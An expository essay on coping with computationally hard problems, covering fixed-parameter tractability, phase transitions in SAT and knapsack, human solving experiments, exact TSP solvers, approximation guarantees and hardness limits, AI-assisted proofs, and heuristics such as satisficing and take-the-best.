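Sometimes only a small part of the input makes a problem hard. Suppose a host has a guest list of 1,000 people, some pairs of whom have quarrelled, and wants to know whether dropping at most ten guests would leave no quarrelling pair. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten people, but the host doesn't need to try them all. At least one person in any quarrelling pair has to go, so the host can pick a pair, try dropping each person in turn, and then do the same with any quarrelling pair that remains. After ten rounds there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 lists to check, however long the original guest list was.

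A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a feature k if some procedure solves every instance in at most

f(k) × n^c

steps, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The function f can grow as fast as you like, but it depends only on k. Doubling the guest list multiplies the host's work by about four at most, whereas it multiplies the number of ways to choose ten people by about a thousand. The choice of feature matters. If the host instead wants to find ten guests among whom nobody has quarrelled, no method of this kind is known, and most complexity theorists think there isn't one.

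The same idea helps with reasoning from evidence. A *belief network* represents uncertain facts as points, with an arrow to each fact from every fact it directly depends on. Each fact also has a table of probabilities. A doctor might use such a network to calculate the probability of a disease given some symptoms. This calculation is NP-hard in general. But if the network is tree-like, with at most one path between any two facts, the calculation is quick because you can update each fact's probability from its neighbours.

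Judea Pearl's method of *conditioning* extends this to networks with a few loops. You choose k yes-or-no facts that break every loop once their values are fixed, solve the network for each of the 2^k combinations of values, and take a weighted average. Ten such facts require 1,024 easy calculations, and fifty require about 10^15.

Dagum and Horvitz (1992), in *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, adapted this method to simulations that give approximate answers. They measured difficulty by how far each fact's probability can vary with the facts it directly depends on, which is easy to compute before starting. If that probability ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, the fact multiplies the limit on the simulation's running time by 2^8 = 256. Fixing three yes-or-no facts that it depends on removes this factor but creates 2^3 = 8 cases to simulate. This lowers the limit 32-fold,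 not counting the work of estimating each case's weight. Observing more facts usually lowers the measure too, so extra evidence can make the calculation easier.

### Loose and tight constraints

An input can have large numbers and a tangled structure and still be easy because its constraints are very loose or very tight. In a random satisfiability problem, for example, each clause might join three basic statements, or their negations, with "or", as in "A or not-B or C", and every clause has to be true. When there are few clauses, many assignments of true and false work and one is easy to find, but when there are many, contradictions soon appear. Problems are hardest, on average, near the point where half of the random formulas are satisfiable.

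A short calculation gives an upper limit for that point. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, because only one of the eight true/false combinations of its three statements makes it false. With n statements and m random clauses, the average number of assignments that work is therefore 2^n × (7/8)^m. This falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per statement. The turning point comes earlier, because a few formulas with many working assignments raise the average.

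Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, give 4.267 as the best estimate of the turning point for very large formulas. The turning point was 4.8 in their own formulas, which had only five basic statements, so the estimate for large formulas is only a rough guide to small ones.

You can measure how tight a knapsack question is by dividing the weight limit by the total weight of all the items, and the target value by their total value. *Computational complexity of decisions* (Franco, 2021) reports simulations of random six-item problems in which the weight limit was about 0.42 of the total weight. The turning point between yes and no answers came at a target of about 0.62 of the total value. If the boxes in such a problem are worth £10,000 in total, the hard question is whether any load within the weight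 limit is worth at least about £6,200. For a target of £4,000 the answer is almost certainly yes, and for £9,000 it is almost certainly no. Someone who needs only £4,000 may therefore have an easy question even if the best load is hard to find.

These turning points come from inputs drawn evenly at random. Franco and colleagues leave open whether the pattern carries over to real-life inputs. For instance, the ratios could be misleading if heavier boxes also tend to be more valuable.

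### Are the same cases hard for people?

Franco asked twenty volunteers to answer 72 yes-or-no knapsack questions each. They saw six items for 3 seconds and then had 22 seconds to decide whether any set of them stayed within a weight limit and reached a target value. They then had 2 seconds to respond.

People answered 75% of the questions near the turning point correctly, compared with 91–92% of the very loose and very tight questions on either side. The gap is larger than it looks, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right. If people either worked out the answer or guessed, they worked out about half of the hard questions and more than 80% of the easy ones.

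Distance from the turning point can be calculated in advance, but it only predicts average difficulty. Franco also used a measure for individual questions, called *instance complexity*:

|target value − highest value attainable| / total value of all items.

A *low* score on this measure means a hard question, despite the measure's name, because the best load barely reaches or barely misses the target. The measure accounted for about 54% of the variation in accuracy between questions, compared with 21% for whether the question was near the turning point. But calculating it requires finding the best load first, so it helps a researcher explain the results more than it helps a loader decide whether to start.

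The same volunteers also had up to a minute to find the best set of items themselves. They found it in 97% of the easy cases and 77% of the hard ones, though they spent longer on the hard ones (46 seconds on average, against 36). Murawski and Bossaerts also found that performance fell with complexity in an earlier knapsack experiment, described in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016).

Franco and colleagues found that people were also less accurate near the turning point when they looked for routes through 20 cities or solved satisfiability puzzles made of switches and light bulbs. Instance complexity accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy on the routes but only 17% on the puzzles. One possible reason is that every puzzle with a solution scores zero, however many solutions it has.

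People may not notice straight away that a case is hard. Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, repeated the knapsack task with twenty people in a brain scanner. They expected brain activity to reflect difficulty early on, since estimating it takes only some adding and a division, but they found no significant difference between easy and hard cases in the first five and a half seconds of the solving period. This is only indirect evidence, because people might notice the difficulty without the scanner detecting it.

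### Running an exact solver

Six items make only 64 possible sets, which a computer can check almost instantly. So it makes sense to run an exact solver with a time limit. This is a program that looks for the best answer and proves that nothing beats it. The solver built for the US spectrum auction also had a time limit. Even some very large problems take little time. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* describes a shortest walking tour of 383 mountains that took 0.88 seconds to compute on a desktop machine, although there are more than 10^800 possible tours.

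If the solver finishes, you have the answer, and it no longer matters how hard the general problem is. If it runs out of time, you've learned only that this program needed longer on this input. Another program, or another way of formulating the problem, might still work.

With enough computing time, exact methods can solve much larger cases. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) describe how to check the solution to a travelling salesman problem from chip design. A heuristic program had already found a tour of 142,382,641 units but could not guarantee that it was the shortest.

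To prove that no tour was shorter than the heuristic's, the researchers first relaxed the problem by allowing fractions of a link between cities, such as half of one link and half of another. The relaxed problem still allows every real tour, so its minimum length is at most that of the shortest tour. They then added 18,312 conditions that every real tour meets, which raised this lower bound to within 963 units of the length of the heuristic's tour. Finally, they divided the remaining possibilities into branches and showed that no branch contained a shorter tour.

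The solution took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines between February 2005 and April 2006. Checking the proof took about 569 hours, roughly 2,000 times less.

The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* lists this as the largest instance solved. The largest that uses travel times from a road map is a walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, which also gives the computing times for four earlier road-map tours:

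| Tour | Places | Year solved | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 49,603 | 2016 | 231 years |
| UK pubs | 49,687 | 2018 | 250 years |
| Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 2021 | 97 years |
| Japanese stores | 40,426 | 2024 | 43 years |

The pub tour took about two and a half times as long as the Dutch one, even though it had 8,000 fewer places. Better methods probably explain part of the difference, but the number of places is a poor guide to the time needed.

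### Predicting larger cases

Running times on small inputs can support very different predictions for large ones. Suppose a solver takes 1 second on 50 items and 2 seconds on 60. If the time grows as a fixed power of the number of items, that power is about 3.8, and 400 items will take about 45 minutes. If the time doubles with every ten items, 400 items will take about 1,100 years. A test with 100 items would help distinguish the two cases, because it should take about 14 seconds in the first and 32 in the second.

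It is best to time several inputs at each size and look at the slowest as well as the average. The test inputs should also resemble the real ones in how large their numbers are and how tight their constraints are. Even then, a steady trend doesn't prove that the solver runs in polynomial time, and predictions from it become less reliable the further they go beyond the sizes tested.

### Giving up too soon and trusting small tests

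People who give up because the general problem is NP-hard can usually cite a proof but no running times. The proof is the same whether they are packing a van with 10 boxes or 10,000, so if they never mention the size of their case, they probably haven't checked whether it is hard. The mistake becomes clear when someone runs a solver and it finishes. Until then it is easy to miss, because the van still leaves on time with a slightly worse load.

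People who trust success on small cases have measured running times only on inputs that are smaller or easier than the real one. One warning sign is that the running time multiplies by the same factor each time the input grows by a fixed amount. Another is that all the test cases are loosely constrained. A solver that handles random formulas with two clauses per statement may still fail on formulas of the same size with 4.3 clauses per statement. People tend to discover this mistake at the deadline, when the solver is still running, and it does the most harm when nobody has prepared another load.

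## Accepting an answer with a guaranteed error

If an exact solver is too slow, you may still be able to find a load that is provably not much worse than the best one. An *approximation algorithm* does this in polynomial time, with a proven limit on how far its answer can fall short of the best for any input.

Computer scientists usually express the limit as a ratio. A knapsack method with a ratio of 0.9 always finds a set worth at least 90% of the best one. For tours, where shorter is better, a ratio of 1.5 means the method's tour is never more than one and a half times as long as the shortest. These ratios allow for the worst possible input. The answer may be much closer to the best one on your input, and you can often work out how close without finding the best one.

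### Ten items and a weight limit

Bossaerts and colleagues set out a knapsack problem that is small enough to check by hand. The weight limit is 265, and there are ten items:

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 21 | 1.476 |
| 2 | 141 | 97 | 1.454 |
| 3 | 46 | 32 | 1.438 |
| 4 | 30 | 21 | 1.429 |
| 5 | 74 | 52 | 1.423 |
| 6 | 105 | 75 | 1.400 |
| 7 | 119 | 86 | 1.384 |
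| 8 | 160 | 116 | 1.379 |
| 9 | 59 | 43 | 1.372 |
| 10 | 71 | 54 | 1.315 |

The obvious shortcut is the *greedy* method, which takes items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing else fits. The table lists them in that order, so the method takes items 1 to 5, with a total weight of 223 and a total value of 322. That leaves 42 units of capacity, but the lightest remaining item, item 9, weighs 43.

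The best set is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. Items 2 and 5 leave 116 units of capacity, exactly the weight of item 8. The greedy method fills 74 of those units with items 1, 3 and 4. Each is worth more per unit of weight than item 8, but together they are worth only 107, while item 8 is worth 160.

Sartaj Sahni's method avoids some of these mistakes by trying many starting points. You choose a small number k, pack each possible set of k items in turn, and fill the remaining space greedily, skipping anything that doesn't fit. Then you keep the best result.

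| k | Possible starting sets | Best set found | Value | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 322 | 85.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 367 | 97.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 372 | 99.2% |
| 3 | 120 | 2, 5, 8 | 375 | 100% |

No pair of items leads to the best set. If you start with items 2 and 8, for example, the method adds item 1 because it has the highest value for its weight, and then item 5 no longer fits. With k = 3, the best set is one of the starting points.

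For ten items, this takes more work than listing the possibilities, since Bossaerts and colleagues count only 82 sets that leave no room for another item. It saves work on larger problems, because 1,000 items give about 500,000 pairs to start from but 2^1000 possible sets.

### Measuring the shortfall without the best answer

The last column of that table uses the optimum, which someone who needed the method wouldn't know. They can still find an upper limit on the optimum by relaxing the problem, much as the researchers did to get a lower limit for the 85,900-city tour.

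If you could cut the items up, like the sand and gravel in the easy version of the van problem, the greedy order would give the best load. You would take items 1 to 5, worth 322, and fill the last 42 units with 42/75 of item 6, worth 58.8, for a total of 380.8. No set of whole items can be worth more than that, and since all the values are whole numbers, the most a set could be worth is 380.

Someone who has found the set worth 367 therefore knows that it is at most 13 below the optimum, without knowing the optimum. The set is worth at least 96.6% of the best one. (The true shortfall is 8.) This check works however you found the set, so you can use it on a load that somebody packed by eye.

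The ceiling of 380 is 5 too high, so someone who had found the best set would know only that no other set could beat it by more than 5. To prove that none beats it, they would have to lower the ceiling or search further.

### A limit for every input

Sahni's method also guarantees, before you see the items, that the set it finds will fall short by less than 1/(k+1) of the optimum. The set is worth more than half as much as the best set when k = 1, more than two-thirds when k = 2, and more than 90% when k = 9.

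If the best set has k items or fewer, trying every starting set of up to k items will find it. Otherwise, one of the starting sets consists of the k most valuable items in the best set. If the greedy filling from there skips an item of the best set, then before the first such skip it has added only items worth at least as much per unit of weight as the skipped one, so it can lose value only on the space still empty. The skipped item doesn't fit in that space, so the loss is less than the item's value. The best set contains k other items worth at least as much, so the skipped item is worth at most 1/(k+1) of the set's total value.

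When k = 0 the formula guarantees nothing, and the greedy method can do very badly. If a bag holds 100 kg, the method takes a £2 trinket that weighs 1 kg and then has no room for a £100 machine that weighs 100 kg.

In the ten-item problem, the advance guarantee for k = 1 is only that the set is worth more than half of the optimum, but solving the relaxed problem shows that it is worth at least 96.6% of the optimum. Calculating such a bound for your own input is worthwhile because the advance guarantee must also hold for inputs like the trinket and the machine.

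A *polynomial-time approximation scheme* is a family of polynomial-time methods that includes, for any percentage below 100, one that guarantees at least that percentage of the best possible value. Sahni's methods form such a scheme, but they are slow when the guarantee is high. The work grows roughly as n^(k+1), and guaranteeing 99% takes k = 99, so the work grows roughly as n^100.

Rounding the values takes much less computation. The dynamic programming table for knapsack can instead record the smallest weight needed to reach each total value. Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to fit on its own, and you round every value down to a whole number of units, where a unit is one ten-thousandth of the highest value. Rounding loses less than one unit per item, so the total loss is less than 100 units, or 1% of the highest value. The best set is worth at least as much as the most valuable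 item, so the loss is also less than 1% of the best set's value. No item is worth more than 10,000 units, so the table has at most about 100 × 1,000,000 = 10^8 entries, which a computer can fill in a fraction of a second.

Some defenders of expected utility concede that people can't maximise it exactly but say that they come close. Bossaerts and colleagues reply that approximating an answer is often as hard as finding it. That is true of many problems, but not of knapsack, their main example. If the value of a shopper's basket is the sum of the values of the goods in it, a fast method can find a basket worth within 1% of the best one.

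### Tours

The travelling salesman problem is harder to approximate, and how much harder depends on the distances. In the *metric* version, going straight from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. In the 1970s, Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a method for this version with a ratio of 1.5:

1. Find the shortest network of roads that connects all the places.
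2. Mark the places where an odd number of these roads meet. Pair them up so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, and add a road between each pair.
3. An even number of roads now meets at every place, so a round trip can use each road exactly once. Follow that trip, skipping places you have already visited.

Fast methods exist for each step. The lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) point out that the network in step 1 is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg of that tour leaves a network that still connects everything. The roads added in step 2 total at most half the length of the shortest tour. A trip that visits only the marked places, in the order of the shortest tour, is no longer than the full tour. Its alternate legs form two pairings, so the shorter pairing is at most half the length of the trip.

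The person planning the tour can again get a tighter bound than the general guarantee. If the network is 100 km long and the added roads total 30 km, the tour is at most 130 km. The shortest tour is at least 100 km, so this one is at most 30% longer.

*A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan, 2020) was the first paper to improve on 1.5 for metric tours in general, lowering it to 1.5 − ε, where ε is a constant greater than 10^−36. The method is similar but starts from a random network, chosen with the help of a relaxed problem, and the guarantee covers the tour's average length. *From Trees to Polynomials and Back Again* (Gurvits, Klein and Leake, 2023) raised the proven saving to more than 10^−34. For a tour of 1,000 km, the saving could be as little as 10^−28 metres, far less than the width of a proton.

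The result matters to theorists because it shows that a guarantee below 1.5 is possible, but the difference is too small for a driver to notice. The method may be much better than anyone has proved. Karlin and colleagues knew of no input on which its average tour was more than 4/3 the length of the shortest. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) mentions inputs on which this ratio reaches 11/8 and proves that it is at most 10/7 for one class of inputs.

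Fast methods can guarantee more when the distances have extra structure. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) gives a ratio of 89/64, or about 1.39, when distance is the number of links in a network, such as stops on a railway. This is the first improvement on 1.4 in 14 years. They compare the tour with the minimum of a relaxed problem, and a planner can make the same comparison. In one example, the relaxed problem has a minimum of 26 links and their method finds a tour of at most 27, so the tour is at most one link too long.

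Time spent at each stop gives a delivery problem a different kind of structure, because it makes the legs more alike in duration. Suppose every leg takes between 50 and 60 minutes, including a share of the time at the stops on either end. Any tour is then at most 20% longer than the shortest. The previous best method guaranteed a tour at most about 17% longer. *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that lowers this to 10%. It constructs two tours in different ways and keeps the shorter one. The constructions have different worst cases, so the two tours can't both be at their worst on the same input.

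### Where approximation becomes intractable

Without the metric condition, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio unless P = NP. *TSP with Predictions* (2026) credits this result to Sahni and Gonzalez, who proved it in 1976. Airline fares can break the condition, since a direct flight sometimes costs more than two flights through a third city.

The proof uses another NP-complete problem, deciding whether a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. If some fast method always found a tour at most ten times as expensive as the cheapest, it could also solve this problem. Suppose a map has 100 towns, and travel costs £1 between towns with a direct road and £1,000 between any other two. If the round trip exists, the cheapest tour costs £100, so the method would find one for at most £1,000. If it doesn't exist, every tour uses at least one £1,000 leg and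 costs at least £1,099. The cost of the tour the method finds would therefore show whether the round trip exists. The same argument works for any other ratio if you raise the higher charge.

If the traveller can pass through a city twice, however, you can replace each fare with the total fare of the cheapest route between the two cities. This makes the problem metric, so Christofides's method applies again, provided that fares are the same in both directions.

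In maximum 3-satisfiability, the task is to make true as many as possible of the three-statement clauses described earlier. Each clause is false for only one of the eight ways to assign true or false to its three statements, so tossing a coin for each statement makes 7/8 of the clauses true on average. A fast procedure can guarantee 7/8 by settling the statements one at a time, choosing each value so that this average never falls. Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a higher fraction unless P = NP, even when some assignment makes every clause true.

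Håstad proved a similar result for equations that say whether the sum of three variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even. Setting the variables by coin toss satisfies half of the equations on average. Liu and colleagues explain that it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of equations where one assignment satisfies almost all of them from sets where no assignment satisfies much more than half. Researchers use this to prove limits on approximating the shortest tour. If every distance is 1 or 2, the length of a tour is the number of places plus the number of legs of length 2. Researchers can then translate equations into places so that each unsatisfied equation adds legs of length 2 to the tour.

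Some limits depend on a further unproved assumption. Suppose a host with two rooms wants to separate as many quarrelling pairs of guests as possible, which is the *Max-Cut* problem. If the host places guests one at a time, each in the room that separates more of their quarrels with people already placed, at least half of the quarrelling pairs will be separated. A more sophisticated method by Michel Goemans and David Williamson guarantees about 0.878 of the best possible number. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that guaranteeing more than 16/17 is NP-hard, and that guaranteeing more than 0.878 would refute the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved claim that a certain other approximation problem is NP-hard.

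| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee | What is impossible unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Any fixed percentage of the best value below 100% | 100% |
| Max-Cut | 87.8% of the best | More than 94.1% |
| Maximum 3-satisfiability | 87.5% of the best | More than 87.5% |
| Metric tour | Just under 1.5 times the shortest | Less than 1.009 times |
| Unrestricted tour | No constant multiple | Any constant multiple |

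You can easily miss these differences if you know only that all five problems are NP-hard. Researchers also don't find useful approximations for every problem. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) surveyed 118 important algorithm problems and found that only about 20% had benefited from approximation.

### Bounds found with AI

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) proved the 1.009 bound in the table in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*. They looked for better *gadgets*, the small pieces of a problem into which a hardness proof translates each equation. For the search they used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code to improve its results. With a new gadget of 12 points and 20 links, they showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee a metric tour within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest. The previous factor was 117/116.

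That still leaves a wide gap between about 0.9% and 50% above the shortest tour. No one has ruled out a fast method that always comes within 1%.

For the related problems of splitting a network into three or four parts, checking a candidate gadget took exponential time. Nagda and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to make the checking program about 10,000 times faster. They then confirmed the final gadgets by brute force, so their theorems don't depend on the faster program being correct.

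Several later papers credit language models with parts of their proofs. Liu and colleagues used GPT 5.6 to choose gadgets and work out inequalities. According to *Settling the Approximability of Submodular Facility Location* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that no method can guarantee a constant ratio for a problem about where to open facilities if it can learn costs only by asking about one set of customers at a time. The proof was complete but hard to read, and the researchers spent several weeks verifying and simplifying it. They then used language models to help strengthen it, showing that the best possible ratio grows with the number of customers, though extremely slowly.

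Humans did less of the work in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026). Anthropic's Claude proposed the main ideas, wrote the checking programs and drafted the text. Other AI agents and separate programs did the checks that the paper describes. A result like this needs an outside check more than a result that its authors worked through by hand.

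AI has also contributed to new approximation methods, though not always to better guarantees. *An iterative rounding 2-approximation for Feedback Vertex Set* (Chandrasekaran, Chekuri and Kulkarni, 2026) uses key ideas from AI tools to prove a conjecture about removing as few points as possible from a network so that no loops remain. The proof leads to a new method with a ratio of 2. Other methods have achieved that ratio since the mid-1990s, and no fast method can do better if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

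### Close in value, different in content

A guarantee applies only to the quantity in its ratio, so a good guarantee on cost may not carry over to profit. Suppose a firm earns £1,200 for a delivery round and the shortest tour costs £1,000. A tour that costs 10% more halves the profit, and one that costs 50% more turns it into a £300 loss.

A percentage can also sound better than it is. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people's knapsacks were worth 97.4% of the optimum on average. But randomly chosen sets of items that left no room for another would have averaged 85.3%, so a guarantee of 85% would be weak evidence that a method works well on problems like these.

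The same people found the best set in only 37.4% of their attempts. A set can be worth nearly as much as the best one yet contain mostly different items. In the ten-item problem, the set worth 372 is within 1% of the best, but the two sets have only item 8 in common. The greedy set is worth only 322 but includes both item 2 and item 5. You would have to add or remove four items to turn the greedy set into the best one, and six for the set worth 372.

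Murawski and Bossaerts counted such changes for every possible set in their eight problems. More valuable sets tended to be closer to the best set, but the tendency was weak. The average correlation between a set's value and its distance from the best set was −0.22.

Some methods estimate the value of the best solution without producing a solution. *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* (Azarmehr and Behnezhad, 2026) gives a randomized method for estimating the length of the shortest metric tour to within a factor slightly below 2. When there are many places, the method looks up only a small fraction of the distances, and it succeeds at least two-thirds of the time. A firm could use such an estimate to decide whether to bid for a contract, but it would still have to find a route for its drivers.

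If only the value of the load matters, it makes no difference which boxes are in it. But Bossaerts and colleagues give each item in the ten-item problem a security that pays $1 if the item belongs to the best set and nothing otherwise. The securities for the five items in the set worth 372 would pay $1 in total, while those for the five in the greedy set would pay $2. Likewise, a committee choosing grant applications within a budget could fund a set worth 99% of the best and still reject two of the three applications in the best set.

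## Using rules of thumb that carry no guarantee

Many intractable problems have no useful approximation algorithm, and where one exists there may not be time to run it. People then use heuristics, which are procedures that tend to work but have no proven limit on their error. The greedy way of packing a knapsack, for example, often does well but can take a £2 trinket and leave behind a £100 machine.

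### Taking the first option that is good enough

In 1955 Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out the procedure that people now call satisficing:

1. Set an *aspiration level*, the lowest result you would accept.
2. Examine the options one at a time.
3. Take the first option that meets the level, and stop.
4. If good options are easy to find, raise the level for next time. If they are hard to find, lower it or look for new kinds of option.

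Someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer of at least $15,000. This rule treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally acceptable, even though $25,000 is better. Simon defends the rule by pointing out that offers often arrive one by one, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

Simon also shows how to find the best acceptance level when the seller knows how likely each offer is. On any day, the best level is the average price the seller would get by refusing that day's offer. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be anywhere between £100,000 and £200,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. The seller will accept anything on day three, so the level for day two is the average offer, £150,000. The day-two offer has a 50% chance of beating that, and averages £175,000 when it does. Otherwise the seller refuses it and gets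 £150,000 on average on day three. The average price from day two onwards is therefore £162,500, which is the level for day one.

Most sellers don't know how likely different offers are. Simon expects them to start with a high acceptable price and adjust it as offers come in. This partly answers an objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that working out a sensible acceptance level may take as much effort as finding the best option. But someone buying their first car has little experience to adjust from, and could easily set the level so low that the first car they see meets it.

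Satisficing can save a lot of work. In the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10^24 ways. For two such positions, Simon looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position whatever the opponent did. He found one in each by examining fewer than 100 lines of play. The saving depends on recognising many won positions at sight.

Settling for less than the best load saves work only if the new target value is easy to reach, because finding a load that meets a target value is still NP-hard in general.

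### Deciding on one good reason

*Take-the-best* is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on something you can't look up, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses *cues*, which are facts that tend to go with a higher score. A cue's *validity* is how often it points the right way when only one of the two things has it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, describe the rule as follows:

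1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, consider the most valid cue.
3. If you know that one city has the cue, and don't know that the other does, choose the first city and stop.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next cue. If the cues run out, guess.

Here is an invented pair of German cities with some of the real validities:

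| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once an exposition site | 91% | No | No |
| Top-league football team | 87% | Yes | No |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | No | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | No | Yes |
| Has a university | 71% | No | Yes |

Take-the-best stops at the football team and chooses City A. Counting cues would favour City B three to one, and adding their validities would favour it 2.26 to 0.87. Under take-the-best, no number of weaker cues can outweigh the first one that separates the cities.

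Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people. They simulated people who varied in how many of the cities they recognised and how many of nine cues about them they knew, from none to all in each case. One of the competing rules was *multiple regression*, a statistical method that weights the cues to best fit the actual populations, allowing for overlap between cues.

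| Rule | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% |
| Add up the validities of the cues each city has | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% |
| Count the cues each city has | 65.6% |
| Use the cues in random order and stop at the first that separates the cities | 64.7% |
| Add validities, and subtract them for cues a city lacks | 62.3% |

On average, take-the-best looked up 5.9 of the 20 available pieces of information, while regression used all 20. Ignoring most of the information did not reduce accuracy in this test.

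The test shows only how well the rules fit known data, not how well they predict new data, because regression got its weights from the same cities it was tested on. The order of the cues mattered little, since a random order scored only 1.1 percentage points lower. The rule at the bottom of the table lost because it sometimes picked an unknown city over a familiar one that lacked many of the cues. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein changed the rule to pick the familiar city in such cases, the gap disappeared.

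Recognition is useful only to people who don't recognise everything. In a small survey of Chicago students, when they recognised only one of two cities, it was the larger one about 80% of the time. Someone who has heard of half the cities, and knows nothing else about them, can use recognition on about half the pairs and must guess on the rest. They get 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% right. If they learn the names of the remaining cities and nothing more, they must guess on every pair and get only 50% right.

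Gigerenzer calls a heuristic *ecologically rational* when it suits the environment in which people use it. Take-the-best suits environments where the best cue is much better than the rest, or where the later cues mostly repeat what the earlier ones show. Other heuristics avoid a calculation. A fielder can catch a high ball without working out where it will land. They can fix their eyes on it and adjust their running speed so that its image rises at a constant rate, which brings them to the right place.

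### Improving an answer by small changes

*Local search* starts from any workable answer and keeps making small improvements until no small change helps. In the ten-item knapsack problem, you could start from the greedy set, items 1 to 5, which is worth 322. At each step you may add an item that fits or swap one item for another. The best swap replaces item 5 with item 7, which raises the value to 367. No further addition or swap within the weight limit raises the value, so the search stops.

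The best set, items 2, 5 and 8, is worth 375. To reach it from the set of five, you would have to remove four items and add two. The method can't do this because additions and one-for-one swaps never reduce the number of items. It never removes an item without replacing it, since that always lowers the value.

Allowing larger changes helps a little. Swapping two items for two others lets you replace items 2 and 7 with items 6 and 8, which gives 372, but then the search gets stuck again. Larger changes also take longer to check. With 500 of 1,000 items packed, there are 250,000 one-for-one swaps and about 1.6 × 10^10 two-for-two swaps.

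Another remedy is to restart from a different point. If you start with items 5 and 8 and add the most valuable item that fits, you reach the best set in one step. You can't tell in advance which starting point will work, so people usually try many and keep the best result. Good versions of local search can do extremely well. Keld Helsgaun's program, which exchanges a few links at a time, found the shortest tour of the 85,900 points.

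Local search makes sense when small changes are quick to evaluate and the deadline is uncertain, because you always have a usable answer. John Pollock's advice to improve a master plan piece by piece is a kind of local search, and it too can miss improvements that require several changes at once. For example, changing only your job or only your home might make your week worse, while changing both would make it much better.

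### Rules worked out in advance

A person can also do the thinking before the question comes up, or let others do it. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill used this idea to answer the objection that nobody has time, before acting, to work out how an action will affect the general happiness. He pointed out that sailors take the *Nautical Almanac* to sea with the positions of the sun and stars already calculated. In the same way, people go through life with their minds made up on common questions of right and wrong, and Mill thought that humanity's whole past had given them time to learn how actions tend to turn out.

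The comparison shows well how a rule can save work, since one long calculation, made without a deadline, serves thousands of sailors. It is weaker on accuracy. Astronomers calculate the almanac from a theory that predicts positions very closely, and any navigator can check an entry against the sky. But nobody has derived the rule against lying from a calculation of consequences, and when somebody breaks it, we rarely find out what would have happened otherwise.

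An almanac can also have a separate entry for every hour, but moral situations differ in too many ways to list individually. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish about a million situations, and a hundred distinguish about 10^30. A usable rule therefore has to treat many different situations alike, and it will sometimes be wrong. Mill accepted that people must go back to the underlying principle when two rules conflict, which leaves them with a hard calculation in the unusual cases, where they have the least experience.

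### Cheaper, or more accurate?

The usual argument for a simple rule is that it saves time, which may be worth a small loss of accuracy. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue that a simple rule can also be more accurate than a complex one when data are scarce, even with unlimited computing power.

Suppose a firm wants to predict how long unloading will take at one customer's site. It knows the average time across all its customers, but not that this site's true average is 4 minutes longer. Using the overall average would misjudge the site's average by 4 minutes, a squared error of 16. The firm could instead average its records for that site, but times there vary from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The average of n visits then has an expected squared error of 100/n, which is 25 after four visits and 4 after 25. Until it has made seven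 visits, the firm can expect a smaller squared error from the overall average than from the site's own records.

Statisticians call the constant 4-minute error *bias* and the variation between samples *variance*. The course notes *Model complexity* use these concepts to explain why simple models succeed. A model that gives every cue the same weight is biased, but chance features of a small sample affect it less than they affect regression. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski and colleagues compared the methods on 20 prediction tasks, including school dropout rates and fish fertility. On cases not used to fit the models, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, equal weights 69% and regression 68%. This is better evidence than the German cities comparison because it tests prediction. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also mention a medical rule with only three yes-or-no cues that sorted heart-attack patients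 into high and low risk more accurately than standard statistical methods using up to 19 variables.

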